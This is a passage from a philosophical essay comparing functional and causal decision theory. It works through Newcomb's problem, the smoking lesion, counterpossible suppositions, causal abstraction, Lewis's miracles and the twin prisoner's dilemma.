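The equations also differ in where observations enter. A causal decision theorist who learns something new updates her probabilities and then sets ACT as before. Under functional decision theory, a new observation changes the input to the decision function, so the agent sets a different node. Similarly, 678 × 987 and 678 × 988 need separate nodes in a model of the calculators.

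Yudkowsky and Soares explain the contrast using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between tokens and types. The word "banana" contains three tokens of one type, the letter *a*. Crossing out the last letter removes one token and leaves the other two. On this account, a causal decision theorist intervenes on the token "my action is *a*", and a functional decision theorist intervenes on the type. Levinstein and Soares's slogan for this is "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." Their agent supposes a different final output wherever anything computes it, whereas the engineer who overwrote a running sum changed one step of one run.

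The gloss specifies how far the imagined change reaches, but not what kind of change it is. Crossing out all three *a*'s in "banana" removes every instance of the letter from the word, but *a* is still the first letter of the alphabet. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a discussion published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, summarizes functional decision theory as choosing the output with the best effects across all instances of one's algorithm. That could describe a change to every instance, but in the equation the agent changes a single variable on which the instances depend.

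### $990,000 against $11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the equations to Carl, who follows causal decision theory, and Fiona, who follows functional decision theory. In Carl's graph, no arrow leads from ACT to the contents of box B, so the box has the same probability p of being full whichever action he imagines. In Fiona's graph, arrows lead from D to both her act and the prediction. The probability that box B is full becomes 0.99 when she sets D to "one box" and 0.01 when she sets it to "two boxes".

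```
Fiona, one box:     0.99 × $1,000,000                  =  $990,000
Fiona, two boxes:   0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000  =  $11,000

Carl, one box:      p × $1,000,000
Carl, two boxes:    p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000  =  p × $1,000,000 + $1,000
```

Fiona takes one box. Carl takes two because that gives him $1,000 more than taking one for every value of p. If he knows himself well enough to foresee this choice, he also knows that p is about 0.01, so he expects $11,000 from two boxes and $10,000 from one.

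Carl and Fiona therefore agree that someone in Carl's position who takes both boxes can expect $11,000. They disagree about what he could have expected from taking one box. Carl calculates $10,000, and Fiona calculates $990,000. Watching Carl play will not settle the disagreement, because he takes both boxes.

Yudkowsky proposes that Carl try taking one box, just once, out of curiosity. A good predictor would foresee the curiosity, and Carl would probably find the million. The causal decision theorist prefers a test in which an outside force unknown to the predictor presses the button, which would probably leave Carl with nothing. People could carry out either experiment, and each would confirm its proposer's method. Neither experiment quite matches Fiona's equation. The outside force changes Carl's act without changing his decision. A Carl who is curious enough to take one box has different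 goals or beliefs from the Carl who took two. His decision function therefore has a different input, and its value at the original input is still "two boxes".

The comparison of average wealth is more straightforward because it requires no impossible supposition. With this predictor, agents who reliably take one box average about $990,000, and agents who reliably take two average about $11,000. Causal decision theorists usually accept these figures and reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she ignores how people reach their decisions. She would be unfair if she paid people for following a particular theory, such as one that always picks the alphabetically first option, but she pays anyone who predictably takes one box. The higher average is a good reason to want to be an agent who reliably takes one box. Whether it is also a reason to take one box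 after the predictor has left depends on whether the agent should evaluate that act as Carl does or as Fiona does.

### What depends on the function

Fiona's figures depend on the arrow from D to the prediction, which represents what Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. They use this wording to keep the exposition simple, and take no position on whether functions exist as objects.

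Two calculators made in the same factory also have a common cause, but that does not explain why the onlooker still expected the displays in Mongolia and on Neptune to match after she had inspected both devices. Once we know everything about a common cause, no correlation due to it remains.

Mere correlation is weaker than subjunctive dependence. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the Parisian owner had bought a green one, the calculator in Tokyo would still be pink. Causal dependence counts as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies the Parisian display would write a different number if the display were different.

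The scribe example shows that subjunctive dependence is broader than the definition, since the scribe need not be computing the sum herself. In general, something subjunctively depends on a function if it would have been different had the function's output been different. This conditional is itself a counterpossible, so subjunctive dependence can't be used to explain what counterpossibles mean.

Predictors raise a similar problem. Yudkowsky and Soares require only that the predictor in Newcomb's problem have an accurate representation of the agent's decision function, not that she run it. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that the theory needs an account of when two different algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together, and that no full account exists. Yudkowsky uses a single node when the predictor's shortcut provably gives the same answer as Andy's reasoning. When the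 predictor is only usually right, he draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction, and describes his own reasoning as somewhat ad hoc. He justifies the arrow's direction by pointing out that changing a parameter in Andy's algorithm would change the predictor's simulation, but changing her simulation would not affect Andy. This test is sensible, but it changes which program Andy runs without changing the value of any function.

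### Why a lesion is not a predictor

If Fiona asked which choice would be better news, she would also take one box. Evidential decision theory uses this rule, evaluating an action by how likely good outcomes are given that one takes it. Functional decision theorists reject the rule because it treats every correlation alike. Their traditional example is an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes the people who have it love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

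The probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with smoking in place of taking both boxes and cancer in place of an empty box B. An agent who follows the evidential rule and has no independent evidence about the lesion refrains from smoking for the same reason that she takes one box. Carl can use the same graph for both problems, so he smokes for the same reason that he takes both boxes. Fiona needs a different graph for each problem because the predictor reasons about what she will decide and the lesion doesn't. She draws an arrow from her decision function to the prediction but not to the cancer, so she takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in this one.

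Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with an argument that even Carl should accept. Before the predictor has examined him, Carl would sign a binding commitment to take one box, since this would probably get him the million. He would refuse to sign a commitment not to smoke, since it would not protect him from cancer. So the two problems must differ in a way that matters to a decision. But Carl can describe the difference without logical nodes, by saying that an early commitment physically affects the prediction and a choice made after the predictor has left does not.

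In Fiona's model, the lesion influences whether people smoke, but it cannot change the output of their decision function, which is fixed given its inputs. Levinstein and Soares rule out arrows from such physical causes to D when they discuss a similar problem. Yudkowsky and Soares instead use two nodes, one for the function's output given a taste for smoking and the other for its output given a slight dislike of it. The lesion determines which node controls the agent's body. If Fiona gives the lesion probability p, setting the first node to "smoke" gains her only p × $1,000, because that node controls her act only if she has the lesion. The lesion thus resembles the engineer, who made a machine compute g for one run without changing f.

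### Supposing an output that the function does not have

If no physical cause can alter the output of a decision function, then Fiona, who takes one box, imagines something impossible when she sets D to "two boxes". Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory, but regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. (They also argue that causal decision theorists imagine impossibilities of their own, and that supposing a different decision function would not avoid the problem.)

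They give three reasons for confidence. First, mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. Second, Fiona only has to know how things such as predictions would differ if her decision function had another output, so she does not need a theory of every impossible supposition. Third, people already do this fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

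Before anyone proved Fermat's Last Theorem, Yudkowsky says, mathematicians could reason coherently about its being false. After the proof, the same supposition leads to an evident contradiction, from which anything follows. The example therefore supports reasoning about a claim that may be false for all anyone knows. Yudkowsky's earlier defence depends on that kind of ignorance, since his agent does not yet know which of her options are impossible. A causal decision theorist, he argues, imagines a world that the theorist can already see is inconsistent, in which Andy and his copy carry out the same computation and get different results.

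Fiona can't rely on ignorance to the same extent. Anyone who understands her theory can see that she will take one box, and Yudkowsky and Soares give her a probability close to 1 that D is "one box". They consider the objection that she should then take both boxes, since she is 99% sure that box B is full. They answer that she must still ask what would be different if her function had the other output, much as one might ask how the properties of elliptic curves would differ if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. Yudkowsky could reply that an agent who thinks there is any chance of changing her mind does not yet know her decision as a logical fact. But the comparison with Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved more than twenty years before, requires a way to reason from a supposition that one knows to be false.

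The charge that the causal decision theorist imagines an inconsistent world is also weaker than it looks. A world in which Andy and his copy choose differently is inconsistent only if both computers work properly. It is possible, though unusual, if a cosmic ray strikes one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Carl's reasoning to imagining that a well-functioning calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. Without the words "well-functioning", this describes a calculator whose display a technician has rewired. Their better complaint is that Carl wants to know what to decide, but imagines a breakdown between his decision and his act.

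### The missing operator and the supplied graph

Fiona might try to avoid drawing arrows by assuming that her function outputs "two boxes" and deducing what follows. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes how this goes wrong. Suppose an agent can take an action worth 6 or an action worth 7, and knows that she always takes the most valuable action available. If she assumes that she takes the action worth 6, she can deduce that it is the most valuable and therefore worth at least 7, which contradicts its being worth 6.

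Intervention blocks the deduction because it cuts the output off from the beliefs and values that lead to it. The agent recalculates only what depends on the output, such as her act and any predictions of it.

To do this for any mathematical claim, an agent would need what Yudkowsky and Soares call a *true* operator. It takes a sentence and adjusts the agent's probabilities to describe the scenario in which the sentence is true. They give the example of asking how probable the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. With such an operator, functional decision theory would not need a graph:

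```
FDT*(P, x) = the action a that maximizes  E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a))
```

But they do not know how to define the operator, and ordinary conditional probability fails here as it did for the false product 669168. (Researchers have proposed ways to compute such suppositions, with mixed results.)

They therefore require the agent to start with a graph that shows how everything else depends on the value of each logical variable, just as causal decision theory requires a graph of physical causes. Given this graph, Pearl's do operator works on D as it works on any other variable. *operationalizing fdt*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also starts with a graph that its author has already drawn, and defines a "logical do-operator" for it by analogy with the causal one.

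Both theories require a graph. Pearl has explained in detail how to find causal structure through observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory, and they leave open whether it has a satisfactory solution within Pearl's framework.

### What the theory assumes and what it derives

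The recommendation to take one box follows from the graph by arithmetic. If D has arrows to the act and to the prediction, the predictor is right 99% of the time, and an agent should maximize expected utility under do(D = a), then the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Carl's $1,000 advantage also follows by arithmetic, from a graph in which his act does not affect the box and the rule that he should set ACT.

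Yudkowsky and Soares derive neither the arrows nor the rule that an agent should set D rather than ACT. They defend the rule by pointing to the money that Fiona makes. Levinstein and Soares also assume that all instances of a function change together. They write that the instances move in "subjunctive lock-step" whatever the correct theory of logical counterfactuals turns out to be, so they are placing a condition on a theory that nobody has yet.

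In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky answers the objection that he has just assumed his solution to Newcomb's problem by deciding that if one instance of a computation changes, the others change too. He applies the calculator argument to an agent who has examined her own program and the predictor's and still expects her act to match the prediction. Her model needs an unobserved variable that affects both her act and the prediction, and the output of her decision computation is the obvious candidate. He invites critics to produce another graph that fits the same facts, and admits that it would be hard to write an algorithm that finds such graphs.

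The reply partly answers the objection, because it gives a reason to include the node that does not depend on which answer to Newcomb's problem one prefers. But this reason concerns what the agent should expect while she is uncertain of the function's output. It does not establish that setting D to a value other than the function's actual output would also change the prediction.

The probabilities of acts and outcomes are the same in Newcomb's problem and the lesion problem, so Fiona can't use them to decide whether to draw an arrow from D to the box or to the cancer. For physical variables, an experiment can settle this kind of question. For example, pouring water on a sidewalk shows whether wetness makes it slippery. But no experiment can give D a value other than its own, so Fiona relies on her understanding of what predictors and lesions are.

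## The view that abstraction supports only claims about particular runs

The lack of any experiment on D suggests an argument that Fiona's supposition gets no support from causal abstraction:

1. An intervention in an abstract model describes a machine only by way of the physical interventions that ω maps to it.
2. Each of those physical interventions sets the state of some device during some run.
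3. Setting the state of a device never gives a mathematical function a different value at a fixed input.
4. So no physical intervention corresponds to the function's having a different value at that input, and causal abstraction licenses no claim about what would follow if it did.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in exactly these steps. Geiger, Harding and Icard come close when they exclude recursive functions from their computational models. Some critics of functional decision theory come closer when they complain that subjunctive dependence gets the order of explanation backwards. In their view, a brain or a chip does what its physical parts make it do, and what it would do with each input determines which function describes it. They object much less to talk of causes among computations, which devices carry out.

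Under this argument, the engineer can still say that if R had held 7 after the first addition, this run would have output 11. She can also say that whenever someone writes 7 into R at that moment, on any working machine of this design, the output is 7 plus the third input. This general claim covers even runs that nobody will ever carry out. But she can't say that 2 + 3 + 4 would have been 11.

### Where an abstract intervention gets its meaning

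The first step is the one a defender of functional decision theory has most reason to dispute. Inside the coarse model H, do(S = 12) gives a total of 16, although the real processor outputs 0 after the matching overwrite. So an abstract intervention has consequences in the model even without ω, which is needed if those consequences are to be claims about the processor.

James Woodward, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation and manipulability, describes two ways of understanding interventions that differ on this point. On a pure *setting* conception, we may give any variable any value without explaining how it got that value. On the other, an intervention must be a possible process that affects the outcome only through the variable being changed.

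The example of the moon shows why the second conception can't be too strict. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but there may be no physically possible way to change its pull without also affecting the tides in some other way, such as through the gravity of whatever massive object moved it. Woodward still counts the intervention as possible, because we can use Newtonian theory to predict reliably what the tides would do if the moon's pull were different. He distinguishes such cases from interventions that are logically, conceptually or mathematically inconsistent. Giving f(2, 3, 4) the value 11 is one of these inconsistent interventions, so it fails even his lenient test.

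The setting conception would allow the intervention, but it also allows much else. When physicists measure two entangled particles, a conservation law links the two spins. If we may set one spin and read off the other, the first seems to cause the second. Yet physicists commonly take the no-signalling theorems to mean that nobody can intervene on one spin and use the link to control the other. Woodward offers this as a case where requiring interventions to be possible leads to the more plausible conclusion. The calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune resemble the particles in that their displays agree reliably but nobody can use one to control the other.

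The defender might instead add a logical node to the detailed model, L, since the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require L to be purely physical. If L contained a variable for the value of f(2, 3, 4), ω could map an intervention on that variable to an intervention in H, and the agreement condition might well hold. But the abstract intervention would then get its meaning from the detailed one, and the detailed one would raise the original problem again.

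Yudkowsky and Soares could also refuse to look for a licence. They regard the scenarios an agent imagines as tools for choosing, like notes on scratch paper, rather than as beliefs or as worlds that exist independently of her. This is a reasonable account of Fiona's deliberation, but notes can contain mistakes, so some standard of correctness is still needed. If she drew an arrow from D to the cancer, for example, she would give up smoking with no benefit. For do(S = 7), the standard is whether the machine does what H predicts after an overwrite. For do(D = "two boxes"), Yudkowsky and Soares point to how much utility agents who use the method tend to achieve. That may be a good standard for a decision theory, but causal abstraction doesn't provide it.

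So the opening step is sound as a claim about what abstraction can justify, but not about every way a supposition could have meaning. Likewise, the conclusion removes one source of support for functional decision theory but does not refute the theory.

### A different input, a different program and a different value

The step about devices needs little defence. If the engineer writes 5 into a register that already holds 5, she has still set its state, even though the value stays the same. The number of devices doesn't matter either, since overwriting a thousand registers is still an operation on registers.

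Overwriting a running computation cannot change a function's value, because a function is defined by the values it assigns to its inputs. A function that assigns 11 to (2, 3, 4) is not addition, which assigns 9.

The value of f(2, 3, 4) remains 9 even if the engineer makes her machine output 11. This is easy to forget because she can do this in several ways. She can change the first input from 2 to 4, and the machine will correctly output 11 as the value of f(4, 3, 4). She can also overwrite the running sum or install a program that adds 2 to every total.

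One valid way to vary "the output of f" is to change the input. The equation T = f(X, Y, Z) describes this variation, and abstraction supports counterfactuals about it. For example, if someone had typed 679 into the Mongolian calculator instead of 678, the display would have shown 670173. But Fiona needs a different kind of variation, because D stands for her decision function's output at one fixed input, which consists of her actual beliefs, graph and observations.

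Defenders reply that a person's brain implements a decision procedure, and that this procedure determines what her body does. This is true if "procedure" means the program her brain is running. It doesn't follow that the mathematical function this program computes, which has no steps to overwrite, also determines what her body does.

When a programmer is asked to write a program that squares numbers, her code depends on what she believes and how she works things out, not directly on the function. If she thought that 12² was 146 and typed that into a table of squares, the program would output 146. Her beliefs could have been different, and we can intervene on them. Even some of the critics accept, as a rough description, that she writes a program that outputs 144 for 12 because 12² is 144, though they add that nobody designed human brains by consulting a function.

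### Whether a constant can be a causal variable

A variable in a causal model normally has at least two possible values. On the interventionist account, X causes Y only if some intervention that changes X would also change Y. If X has a single possible value, no intervention can change it, so X causes nothing.

Physical constants and laws do not have this problem, although nobody can alter them either. One of the philosopher David Lewis's examples in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) supposes that gravity varied with the inverse cube of distance. A physicist can treat the exponent as a variable and calculate the resulting orbits. Gravity could have followed a different rule in a broad sense, which philosophers express by saying that there is a *possible world*, a complete way for things to be, in which it does. There is no possible world in which 2 + 3 + 4 equals 11.

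While the onlooker doesn't know the product of 678 and 987, she can sensibly ask what to expect if it turns out to be 669168, but that is different from asking what would have happened if it had been 669168. A coin that someone tossed yesterday and left under a cup shows the difference. At first she gives probability one half to heads, just as she gives one half to the product being 669186. Then she lifts the cup and sees tails, and she does the multiplication and gets 669186. She can still ask what would have happened if the coin had landed heads, and the question makes as much sense as before. But she can no longer sensibly ask what to expect if the product turns out to be 669168, because she now knows that it isn't.

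So for all she knew, O_P might have had any of several values, but her ignorance didn't mean that anyone or anything could have given it a different value. Lewis similarly observes that although we are ignorant of much of history, most of us don't therefore think of the past as open in the way the future seems to be.

Ignorance does justify ordinary conditional probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some functional decision theorists hope for an "evidential version" of the theory, in which the agent would condition on her function having a certain output. That version still lacks conditional probabilities for outputs that her function doesn't have.

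### The reply that causal decision theorists imagine impossibilities too

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to those who find Fiona's supposition suspicious by comparing her with Carl, who follows causal decision theory. If Carl lives in a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future, so he can really take only one action. He still deliberates by imagining scenarios in which he takes various actions, and his theory recommends the action with the best scenario. Fiona similarly imagines scenarios in which her function has various outputs, although it can have only one. They argue that if Fiona is deluded about what she controls, then so is Carl, and that any principled objection to her controlling the type of decision she makes will also imply that he doesn't control the token, his particular decision.

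This is an effective answer to one complaint, that there is no point in considering an output that cannot occur. Anyone who makes that complaint would have to say the same about Carl's acts, and deliberation would then be pointless for everyone in a deterministic world.

The argument from abstraction is a separate objection, and it applies whether or not the world is deterministic. Even in a deterministic world, the engineer's overwrite breaks no laws of nature, because it comes from outside the processor and the same laws govern her hand and the processor. Experimenters could do the same to a copy of Andy, the man whose mind runs on a computer, by letting him decide and then reversing the signal to his arm. So people can produce and observe counterparts to a supposition about a single act, but not to a supposition about a function's output.

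The comparison is closer when a model includes the entire universe, including the engineers. Judea Pearl, whose do operator both theories use, wrote that in such a model "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing is left outside the model to intervene. Other philosophers dispute this. If Carl asks what would have happened if he had acted differently, and means to include everything that led up to his act, he can't appeal to an intervention from outside and needs an account of what else would have been different.

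### A few extra neurons

Lewis offers the best-known account. He imagines that Richard Nixon, in his last days as president, had a button that was certain to start a nuclear war if pressed, and that Nixon did not press it. Lewis then asks what would have happened if Nixon had pressed it, supposing the world is deterministic.

If two deterministic worlds have the same laws and match exactly at one time, they match at all times. So a world in which Nixon presses the button without any breach of the actual laws must differ from ours at every earlier moment. Lewis prefers a world that matches ours exactly until shortly before Nixon presses the button. Then a "tiny miracle" occurs, perhaps a few extra neurons firing in his brain. He presses the button, and the war follows. One more tiny miracle would be enough to stop the signal in the wire, but it would leave his fingerprints on the button, the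 click on the tape recorder and his memory of pressing it. Removing every trace would take a great many miracles of different kinds.

On this account, the counterfactual "if A were true, B would be true" is true if B holds in the worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. The most important criterion for similarity is avoiding large and varied violations of the laws of nature. The next is matching our history exactly over as large a region as possible, followed by avoiding small violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. By this ranking, the world with the extra neurons and the war is closer to ours than any of the alternatives.

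Woodward notes that Lewis's miracles closely resemble interventions. Both cut an event off from its usual causes and leave almost everything else unchanged, so that we can see what depends on the event itself.

The miracle involves no contradiction. As Lewis explains, the extra neurons violate the laws of our world but not those of the world in which they fire, since a law of a world has no exceptions there. So when Carl imagines taking one box, he can imagine a possible world, though our laws don't quite hold in it. Fiona can't do the same when she imagines a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that no possible world contains that output. Lewis's method therefore has no worlds to rank and gives her no guidance. Whether it makes every such conditional trivially true is a separate dispute.

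Carl's supposition is possible, but it has its own difficulty. *Why would you do that?*, a blog post whose author generally favours causal decision theory, discusses someone who fears heights and sensibly stays away from the edge of a cliff. If a glitch in her brain had sent her to the edge against all her reasons, she would presumably have turned round at once and gone to see a doctor. If she had gone for good reasons, she wouldn't have been afraid of heights, and since life without that fear may well be better, she would seem to have made a mistake by staying away. Neither case describes the option she was weighing. So to suppose a different act, we must still decide what led to it, just as we must decide which partial product would have been different if a working calculator had displayed the wrong answer.

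### Bets on the past and on the laws

Small miracles also cause problems when the agent's payoff depends on the laws or the past. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised cases of this kind, which Kment presents in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* with the following payoffs. An agent who is certain of determinism can raise her arm or not. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, made it inevitable that she would not raise it.

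```
                   P true     P false
raise arm           $10         −$1
don't raise arm      $1        −$10
```

She has no influence over yesterday or over the laws. So if p is her probability for P, a causal decision theorist who uses Lewis's account calculates as follows:

```
raise arm:          10p − (1 − p)    =  11p − 1
don't raise arm:    p − 10(1 − p)    =  11p − 10
```

Raising her arm is $9 better whatever p is. But she loses $1 if she raises it, because P is then false, and wins $1 if she doesn't, because P is then true. The $10 makes raising her arm look attractive, but she knows that nobody can win it without a different past or a breach of the laws.

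In the other case, the agent is very confident of a deterministic theory L, which is a law if it is true. She can assert L or deny it, and she cares only about saying something true. Suppose L is true and she asserts it. According to Lewis, if she had denied it, a small miracle would have occurred, making L false and her denial true. Now suppose L is true and she denies it. If she had asserted it, a miracle would have made both L and her assertion false. Kment proves the general result that whenever asserting L would result in a true statement, so would denying it. By this reasoning, she never has reason to prefer asserting L, however strong her evidence. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, complain that causal decision theory as it stands is biased against deterministic claims in this way, and would recommend that she deny Newtonian physics even if she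 were confident of it. They blame the usual method of evaluating counterfactuals rather than causal decision theory itself.

*Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a commentary on a chapter of Ahmed's book, differs from Ahmed on the bet on the past. According to the commentary, raising the arm seems the better choice in that bet, and only the case about the laws presents a serious challenge.

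Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce have argued that an agent in this sort of situation faces no genuine decision, so no theory can give her wrong advice. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, answer that people can still choose well or badly there. They describe bets on deterministic histories where two people, each practically certain of a different history, clearly ought to choose differently. Telling both to do as they like would ignore what they disagree about.

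A more direct solution avoids miracles. Jeremy Goodman and Cian Dorr hold that if the agent had acted differently, the laws would have held perfectly and the whole past would have been slightly different. This gives the right answer in both of Ahmed's cases. Kment then changes the bet so that the proposition refers to the *actual* state of the universe yesterday, together with whatever the laws are. On the Goodman–Dorr view, neither would have been different if she had acted otherwise, so she again calculates that raising her arm is $9 better, and again loses $1 by raising it.

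Sandgren and Williamson keep the miracles but restrict their use. Before calculating, the agent rules out any combination of an act and a state of the world that she knows would break the laws. In the bet on the past, this removes the $10 gain for raising her arm and the $10 loss for leaving it down. Raising it would then lose her $1 and leaving it down would gain her $1, so she leaves it down. In Newcomb's problem she usually rules out nothing, because a wrong prediction need not break any law, so she takes both boxes.

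Sandgren and Williamson's rule depends on what the agent knows. A believer in determinism thinks that most of her options would involve a breach of law, but she doesn't know which ones, and the rule lets her take them all seriously until she does. This resembles Yudkowsky's defence of an agent who doesn't yet know which of her options are logically impossible. But the determinist's counterfactual about raising her arm already has a truth value, because of the possible worlds in which she raises it, and her ignorance only determines whether she should let it guide her. In Fiona's case, ignorance would also have to give the supposition its content.

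Kment concedes more. On his theory, an agent should evaluate an act by considering worlds where everything her decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is, and should assume that the act is compatible with all of it. She should therefore use the evidential rule to the extent she thinks that facts her decision doesn't affect determine what she does, and the causal rule to the extent she thinks they don't. Her final evaluation is an average of the two, weighted by her confidence in each assumption. The theory disagrees with orthodox causal decision theory about some versions of Newcomb's problem, and it does so without using logical nodes.

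### When the past and the laws both stay fixed

These disputes have a common source, which partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares's position. An agent controls neither the past nor the laws, so it seems that she should hold both fixed when she compares her options. *Decision-making under determinism* presents this as the root of the problem. Gallow points out in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* that two claims sound true: if you had chosen differently, no law would have been violated, and if you had chosen differently, the universe would not have begun differently. If determinism is true, standard theories of counterfactuals have to reject one of these claims, because no possible world combines a different choice with the same beginning and the same unbroken laws.

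Some defenders of causal decision theory have considered going beyond possible worlds for this reason. The abstract for *Law Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2020), a talk by Sandgren of Umeå University, lists three promising ways to resist Ahmed's argument, one of which is to analyze counterfactuals using impossible worlds. *Fixing the Past and the Laws* also discusses this option and warns that it has drawbacks. A causal decision theorist who adopts it can hardly object to Fiona merely because no possible world fits the scenario she imagines.

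Even so, the impossibility arises at different points for Carl and Fiona. "Carl takes one box" is true in many possible worlds. It leads to a contradiction only when he combines it with the whole actual past and all the actual laws. He can avoid the contradiction by supposing that either the past or the laws were slightly different, though this leads to some strange advice about bets. Fiona has no comparable assumption to give up. A few extra neurons could change what her body does, and a different past could have given her other beliefs or left her running another program, but her decision function would still output "one box" for the input she actually has.

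## The view that one variable can stand for every copy

An overwrite sets the state of a device, and people can coordinate overwrites on several devices. Two technicians, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, could agree in advance to put 669168 on both displays at 5 p.m. on Tuesday. A *joint intervention* is a coordinated change that sets the outputs of several instances to the same value. Supposing a joint intervention may be a compromise between supposing a different value for a function and supposing a change to one run. When Fiona weighs an option, perhaps she only has to suppose that every device running her program gives a different output. This fits MIRI's summary of functional decision theory, which refers to all instances of an algorithm.

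### One variable for two displays

In constructive abstraction, each variable of the coarse model stands for a set of physical variables, and the members of that set need not be close together. So a variable J can stand for both displays. Let X and Y be the two numbers that both calculators hold, and let T be the total that a clerk gets when messengers bring her the displayed numbers and she adds them:

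```
J = X × Y
T = 2 × J
```

The real devices and the real clerk behave as follows:

```
                               Mongolia   Neptune   clerk's total
nobody interferes               669186     669186     1,338,372
technicians change both         669168     669168     1,338,336
technician changes Mongolia     669168     669186     1,338,354
```

The joint overwrite passes the test for abstraction. In the model, do(J = 669168) gives T = 1,338,336, which is the total the clerk gets. The model's total also matches the clerk's for any other number the technicians might agree on, and for changes to the inputs if the same change is made on both devices. If one calculator multiplied 679 by 987 while the other still multiplied 678 by 987, J would have no value, even though both devices were working perfectly. Copies can share a variable only if they have the same input as well as the same program.

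When the Mongolian technician acts alone, he sets only half of what J stands for, so he does not intervene on J, and the two displays no longer agree. The clerk's total matches what the model gives for do(J = 669177), but neither display shows 669177. If we defined J as the average of the displays, the model would be right about the clerk but wrong about a scribe who copies a single display.

The simplest remedy is to exclude overwrites of a single display from the map ω, which translates physical interventions into abstract ones. The definition allows this because every value of J still has a physical counterpart among the joint overwrites. However, the model then no longer covers a cosmic ray that strikes only one of the two calculators.

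Alternatively, we can add an error variable E for the difference between the displays. J now stands for the number on Neptune, the Mongolian display shows J + E, and the clerk's total is 2J + E. When both devices work, E is 0. When the Mongolian technician acts alone, the overwrite is do(E = −18), and the model correctly gives a total of 1,338,354. The joint overwrite sets J to 669168 and leaves E at 0. This model covers every overwrite, but it is no simpler than a model with a variable for each display, because J and E together carry the same information as the two displays.

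The error variable also shows that whether both displays change depends on what we hold fixed. Both change if we change J and hold E fixed, but only the Neptune display changes if we change its number and hold the number in Mongolia fixed. The two descriptions fit the devices equally well, so someone who chooses the variables J and E has already decided to imagine the calculators changing together.

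### One overwrite or two in the prisoner's dilemma

That decision can be worth a great deal of money. Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. Each must cooperate or defect, in separate rooms and without communicating, and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. Suppose that the players are Andy, the man whose mind runs on a computer, and an exact copy of him. Andy's payoffs are:

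```
                     copy cooperates    copy defects
Andy cooperates        $1,000,000            $0
Andy defects           $1,001,000          $1,000
```

The copy's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. Each player gains $1,000 by defecting, whatever the other does, and $1,000,000 if the other cooperates, whatever he does himself. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that Newcomb's problem has this structure, with the full box in place of the other player's cooperation.

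A causal decision theorist reasons that his act cannot affect his twin's choice in the other room, so he defects to get an extra $1,000. His twin reasons identically, and each gets $1,000. A functional decision theorist asks how the reasoning both players share should end. If it ends in cooperation, each gets $1,000,000, so she cooperates.

Now suppose that Andy's program makes him defect, and that experimenters can overwrite either computer's output just before it takes effect. If they change only Andy's output to "cooperate", he gets nothing instead of $1,000. If they change both outputs, he gets $1,000,000. If his program had made him cooperate, changing only his output to "defect" would have raised his payoff from $1,000,000 to $1,001,000, and changing both would have cut it to $1,000. Whichever program he has, "defect" gets him $1,000 more than "cooperate" when only his output is overwritten,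 and $999,000 less when both are.

The joint comparison survives a good deal of unreliability. Let e be the probability that a fault makes the copy do the opposite of what the shared variable says. Then:

```
cooperate:    (1 − e) × $1,000,000
defect:       $1,000 + e × $1,000,000
```

Cooperating is better as long as e is below 0.4995, so the copy need only match Andy slightly more often than a coin would.

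The experimenters could carry out each of these overwrites and count the money. None of the results involves supposing anything impossible, so Carl, who follows causal decision theory, can accept them all. He and Fiona disagree about which result should guide a player who is deciding what to do.

### Whether deciding resembles a joint overwrite

Levinstein and Soares argue that an agent in this position controls more than her own act. They reason that she controls her algorithm, since she is free to cooperate or defect, and that she also controls her twin's act, since her twin implements the same algorithm.

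The argument is persuasive only while "algorithm" can mean either the program or a single run of it. Andy's freedom to cooperate extends only to his own run. The same program runs in both rooms, but changing one run's output does not change the program, so the other run still defects. Overwriting both runs together would change both outputs, but Andy cannot do this from his room.

A defender can answer that overwriting one output makes Andy's computer malfunction, whereas deciding does not. If Andy compares his options without imagining a malfunction, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

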